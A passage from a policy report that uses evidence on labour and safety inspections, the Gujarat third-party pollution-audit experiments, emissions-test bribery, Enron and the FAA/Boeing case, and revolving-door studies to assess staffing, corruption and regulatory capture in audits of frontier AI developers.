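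The gains were almost entirely in registered firms. Each extra inspector raised the share of these firms' workers with a written contract by about one percentage point, from around 75%, and reduced the chance that someone worked informally for a registered firm by 4%. Pignatti puts the overall improvement in compliance at about 1%, measured against the standard of registered firms.

In unregistered firms, most of the effects were close to zero, although fewer people worked excessive hours. Only 3% of people in that sector had a written contract to begin with, and giving workers their full benefits would usually have meant registering the whole business. The inspectors were supposed to cover these firms too, and had a manual on how to find them, but Pignatti thinks they mostly visited firms in official registers. About 60% of Colombia's workers were outside the registered economy, so hiring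 more inspectors did little for the least protected workers.

Registered firms also recovered part of the cost. In a separate survey of larger manufacturers, wages for permanent staff rose, but the firms' payroll contributions, which fund things like public training and family welfare, fell by enough to offset about 40% of the increase. Pignatti could not see how the firms did this, but suspects tax avoidance or evasion, which labour inspectors do not check. Total employment did not change.

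The study covers only 92 combinations of department and year, and several of its results are significant only at the looser 10% level. The estimates become less precise when Pignatti accounts for the same departments appearing year after year. The effect was also smaller in departments where an extra inspector was a smaller addition to the existing hiring programme, as one would expect if each new inspector adds less than the one before.

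Colombia also struggled to fill the new inspector posts it had promised. It met the target in only 22% of cases, counting each department and year separately, and by 2014 only two of the 23 departments in the study had reached their final target. Inspectors earned around half as much as judges. They also had no official vehicles and relied on other agencies or workers' organisations for transport to the firms they inspected, which limited how much they could do.

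### When chance decides whom inspectors visit

Random selection is a still better test than a rounding rule, because inspected and uninspected workplaces should differ beforehand only by chance. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and spent 26% less on compensating injured workers. The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

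A later and much larger study by the same researchers found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 workplaces that took part in a lottery for federal inspections between 2001 and 2010. All had high injury rates, typically two to four times the national average. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, workplaces selected by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries in the year they were selected and the following three. Inspectors visited about 80% of the selected workplaces, and the reduction at those was 4%. The p-value was 0.07, so Arnold Ventures calls the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

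Even the smaller effect would be worth paying for. Each inspection prevented about 0.8 serious injuries and cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because inspectors visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within the next three years.

It isn't clear why the California estimate is twice as high. California's inspectors may have been more effective than the federal ones. But with a sample of only 409 pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the larger study is probably a better guide to the effect of a typical American inspection.

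Both studies measure how a visit affects the workplace inspected, but not the effect of knowing that a visit is possible, because workplaces not drawn in the lottery knew that inspectors might come another year. If that threat made all the workplaces more careful, as fines did among the plants that Shimshack and Ward studied, the comparison would miss that effect. So the studies may understate how much an inspectorate improves safety, and they can't show what would happen if it doubled in size.

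#### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat addressed that question more directly. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double how often inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. They also required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random, so it could not use them on the plants it suspected most.

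The plants that received twice as many inspections complied only slightly better. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the extra inspections finding fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator had chosen itself.

The regulator normally concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest, which might get ten a year, while half of the plants got less than one. Suppose ten plants out of a hundred are extreme violators. A hundred random visits will reach them about ten times, and the other ninety or so will go to plants with much less to clean up. If the regulator can guess well enough to send thirty of its hundred visits to those ten plants, it will reach them three times as often.

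To separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of choosing them at random, Duflo and colleagues built a model of how the regulator picks plants and estimated its main quantities from the experiment. In the model, inspections that the regulator assigns reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, because nobody tested doubling the inspections that the regulator chooses itself. It is also an average over all the visits the regulator chooses, so if the regulator already goes to the worst plants first, an additional visit will probably achieve less.

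Even so, the regulator had poor information about pollution, and the model suggests that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator in this position may gain more from instruments that show which plants are dirty than from more inspectors.

Extra inspectors improved compliance in the Colombian reform, but extra visits barely did in the Gujarat experiment. Two differences may explain this. Colombia's new inspectors could mostly choose where to go, and they went to registered firms, where they could make a difference, while Gujarat's extra visits were assigned at random. A written contract also costs an employer much less than new pollution equipment may cost a factory, so the same pressure may be enough to secure one but not the other.

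None of these studies measures both the number of inspectors and how effective each one is. Kathayat and colleagues and Pignatti measure only the number of inspectors, Kandrac and Schlusche study the loss of staff as a whole, and the American lottery studies compare a visit with no visit. Duflo and colleagues come closest, because their model separates the number of inspections from how well the regulator chooses them. But choosing well is only one part of effectiveness, and the model does not cover whether inspectors report honestly. A separate experiment in Gujarat changed auditors' incentives to be honest by paying them differently, but it did not test the effect of the number of auditors. So nobody can estimate from this evidence how many honest auditors are worth one extra dishonest one, or tell whether numbers would still matter once effectiveness is known.

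### From thousands of workplaces to a handful of developers

Extra inspectors appear to help most where there are very few to begin with. Nearly eliminating supervision of 500 thrifts did great damage, while adding one inspector to a Colombian department that had about twenty brought a modest improvement. Extra inspectors help much less when they don't visit the firms in question, as with Colombia's unregistered firms, or when they are sent to places with few problems, as in Gujarat. A company may also offset better compliance with the rules that inspectors check by complying less with others, as Colombian manufacturers seem to have done with their payroll contributions.

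So few people audit AI at the end of 2026 that the field is closer to thrift supervision in 1984 than to a well-staffed inspectorate. This is a reason to expect the first additional auditors to help a lot, but it is not evidence of how much the hundredth would add.

A ratio of inspectors to workers, like the ILO's, doesn't help determine how many auditors an AI developer needs. At one inspector per 10,000 workers, a developer with 5,000 employees would get half an inspector. The ratio makes some sense for workplace safety, because any worker could get hurt. But the people a dangerous AI model could harm are mostly outside the company, and the work of auditing the developer depends on how many models and safeguards it has and how often they change.

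A labour inspectorate can't visit every workplace, so adding inspectors mainly increases the number it visits. There are so few frontier AI developers that a single audit organisation could visit them all every year, and adding auditors would instead let it examine more of what each developer does. The targeting question that arose in Gujarat would then be which parts of a company to examine, and auditors would need good information from inside the company to decide. They could easily repeat the Colombian inspectors' mistake by concentrating on whatever is easiest to find, such as a publicly released model, and neglecting a more capable one that only the company's staff can use.

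The threat of a random visit would also deter less, because a developer that expects an audit every year knows auditors are coming, and only the choice of what they examine could be random.

Averages are also less useful for judging audits of AI developers. Preventing 4% of serious injuries across 13,000 workplaces is a good result because there are many injuries and each affects a small number of people. With AI developers, most of the harm could come from one failure at one company, and an audit programme could improve average compliance by 4% and still miss that failure. A government also couldn't tell from the developers' track record whether it had enough auditors, because there will never be more than a small number of frontier developers to compare, and it took more than 13,000 workplaces to produce suggestive evidence of a 4% effect.

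The inspectors in these studies could rely on legal enforcement, which most AI auditors cannot. Colombian inspectors could fine a business up to 5,000 times the minimum wage or close it. American thrift supervisors preferred to negotiate, but officials in Washington could issue orders or remove managers if negotiation failed. An extra auditor who can only write a report, and may need the company's approval to publish it, will probably achieve less than an extra inspector did in Colombia. But AI developers have more to lose from bad publicity than most small employers, so a published report could make up for some of the difference if customers or investors read it.

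A small workforce is also vulnerable to departures. Before the Little Rock office moved, its president, Joseph Settle, warned that people with skills such as supervision were "not routinely available in any job market". He was right, and the district went without normal supervision for about two years. AI auditing relies on people whom the developers would like to hire, and in some specialities an audit organisation may have only one or two of them. If they left just before the release of a new model, the organisation would have no time to train replacements, so it would need more people than the routine work requires. Colombia's experience suggests that the government would have to offer attractive pay and working conditions as well as create the posts by law.

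## Corruption: auditors who have a reason to report falsely

Hiring more auditors does little good if they leave findings out of their reports. An auditor may do this because someone rewards it, and the company under audit is often well placed to offer that reward because it chooses and pays the auditor.

Corruption means that an auditor knowingly reports something false, or deliberately doesn't look, in return for a benefit such as a bribe or next year's contract. Suppose an AI developer has promised that two people will approve every copy of its model, and is breaking that promise. An auditor who discovers this and accepts $50,000 from a manager to keep it out of the report is corrupt. So is an auditor who describes a serious gap as a minor one because their contract is up for renewal in the spring, even if nobody offered them anything and they may have broken no law. But if the developer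 shows the auditor the records of one storage system and conceals a second one, where the violations happen, the auditor is not corrupt, because the resulting report is wrong but honest.

A government could not tell these three reports apart, or distinguish them from the report of an auditor who overlooked the problem or lacked the skill to recognise it. An auditor who has worked alongside a company's staff for years may also come to share their sincere belief that the rule is excessive. This is closer to capture, which requires no exchange of favours.

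The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training raises the detection rate and better access raises coverage, but neither makes a corrupt auditor report more of the problems that exist.

### When honesty pays

Let G be what an auditor gains from a false report. It includes any bribe, the future fees that a truthful report would put at risk, and the cost of any work the auditor can skip. Let q be the chance that someone exposes the false report and punishes the auditor, and L what the auditor then loses. An auditor who cares only about money reports truthfully when

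q · L > G.

Many auditors are honest even when it costs them money. The inequality shows how far a system depends on their being so.

The Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories must commission a yearly audit, provides realistic numbers. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about $480 per audit. An auditor who invented the pollution readings saved roughly $520 in travel, sampling and laboratory costs. An audit firm could work for the same plant for up to three years in a row, so a bad report in the first year also risked two more fees, worth $960. G is therefore $520 + $960 = $1,480. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, so a one-year suspension would cost a fully booked team 15 × $480 = $7,200 in fees. Honesty then pays only if q is above 1,480/7,200, or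 about 21%.

Suppose the regulator sends a second team to recheck one audit in five, and that a recheck always exposes a false report and leads to a suspension. The expected loss from lying is 0.2 × $7,200 = $1,440, so lying is still slightly profitable. If the regulator also assigns the auditors, a truthful report no longer costs them future business, and G falls to $520. The same rechecks are then more than enough to deter lying, and a plant would have to add a bribe of more than $920 to buy a false report. But if the regulator suspended only one in four of the auditors it caught, the expected loss would fall to $360 and lying would pay again.

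The example assumes the suspension and the perfect rechecks, and it counts fees instead of profits for simplicity. It still shows why rechecking may not be enough while the plant chooses its auditor.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced these audits in 1996 because official inspections seemed to be failing. Auditors were to visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves, though the rules looked strict in other respects. Auditors needed technical qualifications and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

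By 2009 nobody involved thought the system worked. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost about $800. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality. Industry then went to court to end the audits, arguing that the board wasn't following up on them.

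Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test an alternative on the audits for 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed this type of audit in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. They paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever the report said. Engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the readings by visiting unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeating the measurements in the same places. The auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not which readings the colleges would choose. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The more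 accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Nobody had warned those auditors, so the results show how they reported when they had no reason to expect a check.

The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also bunched between 75% and 100% of the limit.

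| Particle readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks did not bunch just below the limit as the auditors' readings did, so the plants' true emissions don't explain the bunching. True emissions could have bunched there if plants were spending as little as possible on pollution control, or if a captured regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors had apparently reported clean plants as dirtier than they were, because inventing an unremarkable reading was cheaper than taking a real one.

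Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but the remaining bunching in the table shows that some continued.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at their other plants, so the difference was not simply due to better auditors moving to the new system. At least in Gujarat, auditors' reports changed a great deal when their incentives did, although some psychologists have argued that auditors closely involved with a client cannot be impartial.

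About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average). J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

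Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The board's penalties probably explain why. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, the board issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. For plants more than ten times over, it did so in over 70%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from a truthful report.

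The experiment that doubled official inspections in Gujarat ran at the same time and included some of the same plants. In a preliminary analysis, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that the extra inspections reduced pollution by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Making auditors more honest may therefore have reduced pollution more than doubling inspections did, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The inspectors also worked for the state, so the comparison doesn't show whether making third-party auditors more honest works better than adding more of them.

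#### Which parts of the package mattered

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every plant in the new system got all three. There were too few plants to test each measure alone.

The bonus began a year later and probably made the reports more accurate. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. The bonus wasn't assigned at random, though, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks had their own effect, because auditors who had recently had one at a plant that hired its own auditor reported more accurately at such plants afterwards.

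Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, auditors could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Without random assignment, auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency. With random assignment at the old price, auditors would have had to work at a loss. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

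#### What happened to the reform

The board's leadership approved the changes in 2012, but it needed the court's permission and did not introduce them until January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Software now assigns auditors at random throughout the state, and they receive a fixed fee. But by 2019 the board had not introduced on-site back-checks, and its officials read the audit reports instead. 3ie, which funded the experiment, suggests that the reason may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

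The lack of back-checks is a serious omission. An auditor assigned by the board has no client to please but can still save money by inventing readings, and without back-checks the chance of getting caught may be close to zero.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined environmental audit reports on 26 industrial units, including power stations and refineries. *Other important issues*, a chapter in CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, notes that the auditors' air readings did not match those from the board's inspectors or from continuous monitors. Pollution varies from day to day, so the mismatch does not prove that the auditors lied. The reports were not public, so outsiders could not check them for such discrepancies. It is unclear whether auditors are still as honest as they were during the experiment.

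In 2025 India introduced national rules for environmental auditors that ban gifts and require auditors to be assigned at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. However, Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines.

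### Bribes for emissions tests in Mexico City

Car owners in Mexico City had to pass an emissions test twice a year, usually at a private centre. The authorities had made cheating look difficult. A computer read the exhaust directly, so technicians could not type in a false result. The authorities also required cameras in the centres and made unannounced inspections.

Technicians got around this by testing a clean car and entering the details of a dirty one. Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, found signs of this practice in the city's test results for 2003. Different cars rarely produce nearly identical exhaust, so a run of nearly identical readings under different number plates suggests that technicians tested one car in place of several. By this measure, 63 of the 80 centres took bribes.

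Oliva (2015) estimates that 9.6% of car owners paid a bribe of about $20. The bribe was slightly more than the $16 price of a test and much less than the fine for driving without a valid certificate. If technicians had thought they were likely to get caught and lose their jobs, they would presumably have charged more.

The safeguards protected the measurement, but a person still had to tell the computer which car it was measuring. An AI audit could have a similar weakness. Even if an auditor tests a model perfectly, someone has to check that it is the model the company uses.

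### What factory auditors record

Many international brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories meet a code of conduct on working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also recorded fewer if someone on the team had audited the factory before, if the team had less experience or training, or if it was all male.

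Only some of these patterns suggest corruption. Poorly trained teams probably miss more, and returning auditors may concentrate on the issues they noticed last time. Even the payment result has another possible explanation, because factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't. The random draw in Gujarat ruled out this kind of explanation.

Short and colleagues also describe a 2012 fire that killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a standard for working conditions that prohibits such hazards. We cannot tell from the certificate alone whether those auditors were corrupt, careless or misled.

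### Enron and the argument from reputation

One argument for letting companies choose their auditors is that an auditor's reputation is its most valuable asset. Nobody would pay for a report from a firm known to lie, so a firm with many clients should not risk losing them all to please one.

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved Enron's misleading accounts even though Enron provided less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. It paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other work besides the audit. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators began examining the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then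 the firm had lost almost all its business.

Enron's fees were never worth that risk to Andersen as a whole. But the partners who worked with Enron depended on it much more than the firm did, and they decided what to approve. A reputation shared by thousands of colleagues may not restrain the few who handle a large client. Andersen's conviction concerned the destroyed documents, though, and did not establish that the firm had approved Enron's accounts to protect its fees.

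In *Making environmental audits honest*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compare Enron's auditors to the credit rating agencies that gave top marks to their clients' poor investments before the 2008 financial crisis. After Enron, Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

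The Gujarat experiment also directly tested the argument from reputation, because the back-checks showed how accurate each audit firm was. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) graded 17 audit firms that plants had chosen and hired themselves. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, and the difference was statistically significant for seven.

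Some firms were accurate, however, and the market seems to have rewarded them. Plants paid a firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few firms this could be due to chance. Plants that hired the more accurate firm also had about 22% fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues think cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the board that they would comply, while dirtier plants generally chose low-quality audits. The board's head said the board knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

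Reputation kept some auditors honest, but mostly at the plants where honesty mattered least, because a regulator most needs accurate reports on the companies that avoid strict auditors.

### Whether AI auditors face the same incentives

There is no public evidence that an auditor of a frontier AI developer has taken a bribe or knowingly written a false report. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk report while depending on Anthropic for access, which a corrupt auditor would be unlikely to do. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence of honesty, because AI auditing has no regular back-checks. In Gujarat, everyone suspected that the reports were unreliable, but only back-checks showed how many were false.

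A developer's control over publication is a separate problem. OpenAI could use its right to approve what its outside assessors publish to keep a finding from the public, even if every assessor is honest.

The case for worrying about corruption in AI audits therefore rests on the auditors' incentives. Developers generally choose their auditors, decide what they can see, and pay some of them. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of the result, but this does not guarantee that they will be invited back. METR has no fee to lose but still needs access, so its G is not zero. However, its donors would have little reason to keep giving if they learned that it had softened a report. Commercial auditors may have more at stake with a single client. Accenture, which owns Faculty, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. That is a potential conflict of interest, as Andersen's consulting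 for Enron was, but it is not evidence that Faculty has reported falsely.

The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. Suppose an auditor has N clients who each pay a fee F. A truthful report would lose one client, while exposure as a liar would lose all of them. Leaving aside bribes and skipped work, honesty pays when q · N · F > F, or

q > 1/N.

With 15 clients, a 7% chance of exposure is enough to give an auditor a financial reason to be honest. With four clients, the chance has to be above 25%, and with only one, even certain exposure gives the auditor no such reason. An auditor with other income that depends on its reputation, such as government contracts, has more to lose and so is less likely to report falsely. The shortage of AI auditors also gives them some bargaining power, because a developer that dropped a respected auditor after a critical report might struggle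 to replace it, and outsiders would notice.

What an auditor stands to lose might not be enough to deter bribery. Delaying a major model could cost a developer far more than a small audit organisation earns in a year, so the developer could afford to offer more than the auditor would lose. But the developer would also be taking a large risk, because it could lose customers and face prosecution if it were caught buying a safety report.

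The biggest difference from Gujarat is that false AI audits would be harder to expose. A second team can measure a factory's smoke again ten days later, but an AI developer may have changed its model by then. The result of a test for dangerous abilities also depends on how hard the tester tries. An auditor who would rather find nothing can stop early and truthfully report finding no dangerous ability. If a second team later finds one, it will be difficult to prove that the first team held back on purpose.

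Other claims are easier to recheck. A second team could check who approved each copy of a model, or how much computing power the developer used to train it, as long as the developer has kept the records and cannot alter them.

There are far too few AI audits for overseers to detect false reports by looking for suspicious patterns, such as test results that repeatedly fall just short of the level at which a developer has promised to take extra precautions. Duflo and colleagues had more than 1,000 pairs of readings to compare, and Oliva had test results for 1.6 million vehicles. An overseer of AI audits would instead need a second team to recheck individual audits, using a saved copy of the model exactly as the first team tested it.

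## Regulatory capture: overseers who come to serve the industry

Regulatory capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the industry's interests over the public's. Bribery can cause it, but it often happens without any payment. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine how it supervised banks. Beim reported in 2009 that a number of people thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference" to banks, and had looked for problems less aggressively as a result. None of the supervisors seemed to have acted for personal gain, according to the online magazine ProMarket. Threatening to punish false reports would have changed little, because the supervisors may well have believed what they wrote.

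### How economists came to suspect regulators

The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought companies often want the government to keep out competitors rather than give them money, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. For example, the agency that licensed American airlines had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

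Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that this test is too easy to meet, because almost any rule benefits somebody. They think anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the change.

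Some famous evidence fails this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways, because it would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. His letter shows only what he expected to happen, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is weak if the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation but they still exceed its costs, which leaves the public better off than no regulation would. Capture is strong if the costs exceed the remaining benefits, so that the public would gain from abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. Audits of AI developers could be strongly captured if they found little but reassured governments enough to prevent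 stricter rules.

### How an honest overseer comes to side with the industry

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a survey of the research, covers several routes to capture, including future jobs, the supply of information, threats and influence over committees. Future jobs are the best known. An official who may apply to a company next year has a reason not to annoy it now, even if nobody there has mentioned a job.

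Companies can also influence an overseer through what they know. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that in fields as complex as finance, even a well-intentioned regulator may make decisions that suit the industry because it needs specialised information from the companies. An AI developer could similarly steer an audit by sincerely explaining which risks it thinks are worth testing.

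Long contact with an industry may change what its overseers believe. In what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, regulators adopt the industry's worldview and conclude that doing what the industry wants best serves the public. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, constantly deal with the lawyers who defend companies but rarely meet those who sue companies on behalf of investors. ProMarket suggests the SEC's lawyers may absorb the defence lawyers' hostility to such suits.

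An industry that influences standards can bias oversight before any inspection takes place. The inspectors who weighed trucks in Texas could be honest and still protect the railways, because the weight limit itself favored the railways. If AI developers wrote a weak standard for protecting their models from theft, even an honest auditor who applied it would certify weak protection.

The last route to capture is through politicians, who control an agency's budget and leadership. But other political pressure is easily mistaken for capture. Many people considered the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, to be captured. Christopher Carrigan's research, summarised by Moss and Carpenter, found that pressure in the industry's favour also came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency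 conflicting aims. At the American mine safety agency, political appointees affected enforcement beyond any effect the industry had.

Auditors can be captured in any of these ways without being dishonest, and hiring more of them may do nothing to prevent it. In the earlier example, a developer has 20 controls, one of them faulty, and auditors notice 80% of the faults they examine. Suppose the auditors have adopted the developer's view that ten of the controls are formalities, so they never examine those. With time for eight examinations, they catch the fault with probability 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32, as before. Doubling the team would otherwise raise this to 0.64, but because the auditors examine only ten controls, it rises to just 0.8 × 10/20 = 0.40, and adding more auditors who share the developer's view would not raise it further.

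More staff can make an overseer less dependent on the company for information. An overseer with its own biologists and engineers can design its own tests and needs fewer explanations from the company. According to Moss and Carpenter, the American public health agencies that kept some independence from industry had developed their own scientific expertise. But if the new staff all come from the industry, they may bring its outlook with them.

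### Southwest's overdue inspections and Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees US aircraft safety, has had trouble both with its own officials and with work it delegated to companies. In 2006 and 2007, FAA managers let Southwest Airlines fly 46 planes that were overdue for safety inspections and ignored their own inspectors' concerns, according to the US Department of Transportation. One inspector, Charalambe Boutris, said that when he tried to ground planes after finding cracks, supervisors who were friendly with the airline stopped him. More inspectors would have made little difference while the same supervisors could overrule them.

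Delegation raises a different problem, because the company being checked pays the people who check it. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the work on its behalf. Since 2009, Boeing has managed its own group of these employees under FAA oversight.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In 2020 the US House transportation committee reported that, at Boeing's urging, FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts on other safety questions. It also described a 2016 internal Boeing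 survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Capture doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a company can deceive even an overseer who is loyal to the public. The FAA also had a practical reason to delegate. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the certification work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the work, and barred Boeing's managers from interfering with them.

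Much like the FAA with MCAS, the outsiders who reviewed OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss could assess only what the company told them about.

### What officials do before they leave for the industry

The prospect of a job in industry could make officials softer or tougher. Leniency helps an official get hired if a company wants someone with friends in the agency, but a tough record helps more if it wants someone who understands the rules and knows how to fight a case.

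deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested these predictions on 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms, where they could end up defending clients against the SEC. The researchers looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether it also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the chief executive.

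SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher than their colleagues. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a firm with the median level of specialisation, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. But some outcomes were weaker when the lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff, which is where one would expect connections to be most valuable.

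The study covers only cases that the SEC had already decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have dropped a case earlier, and deHaan and colleagues had no data on that. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that a single study could track every effect of the revolving door.

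Banking regulators show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators. More officials moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs. Lucca and colleagues suggest that officials gain by learning complicated rules and then selling that knowledge, which would give them a reason to favour complexity more than leniency.

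This is only indirect evidence about individual officials. Banks in trouble with their regulator probably need more people who understand regulation, so they may hire more former officials regardless of how lenient those officials had been. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot rule out leniency by some officials.

Evidence from patents suggests the opposite. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more of the patents sought by firms that later hired them, largely law firms that file and argue applications for clients. Examiners were also lenient towards other prospective employers, especially in years when those firms were hiring. The resulting patents were broader in scope and, judging by how often later patents cited them, lower in quality. An older study of the Federal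 Communications Commission, which Lucca and colleagues cite, found that commissioners who went on to work in the industry voted more in its favour in their last year.

*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on SEC staff inconclusive, and *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) emphasises that findings differ by agency. This may be because officials at different agencies impress future employers in different ways. An SEC lawyer who wins a large penalty shows litigation skill that a law firm can later use for its own clients, whereas a patent examiner does a law firm a direct favour by approving its application. An AI auditor who hopes to work for a developer is closer to the patent examiner, because a lenient report would directly help the developer. But a developer hiring for its safety team may want someone known for finding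 serious faults.

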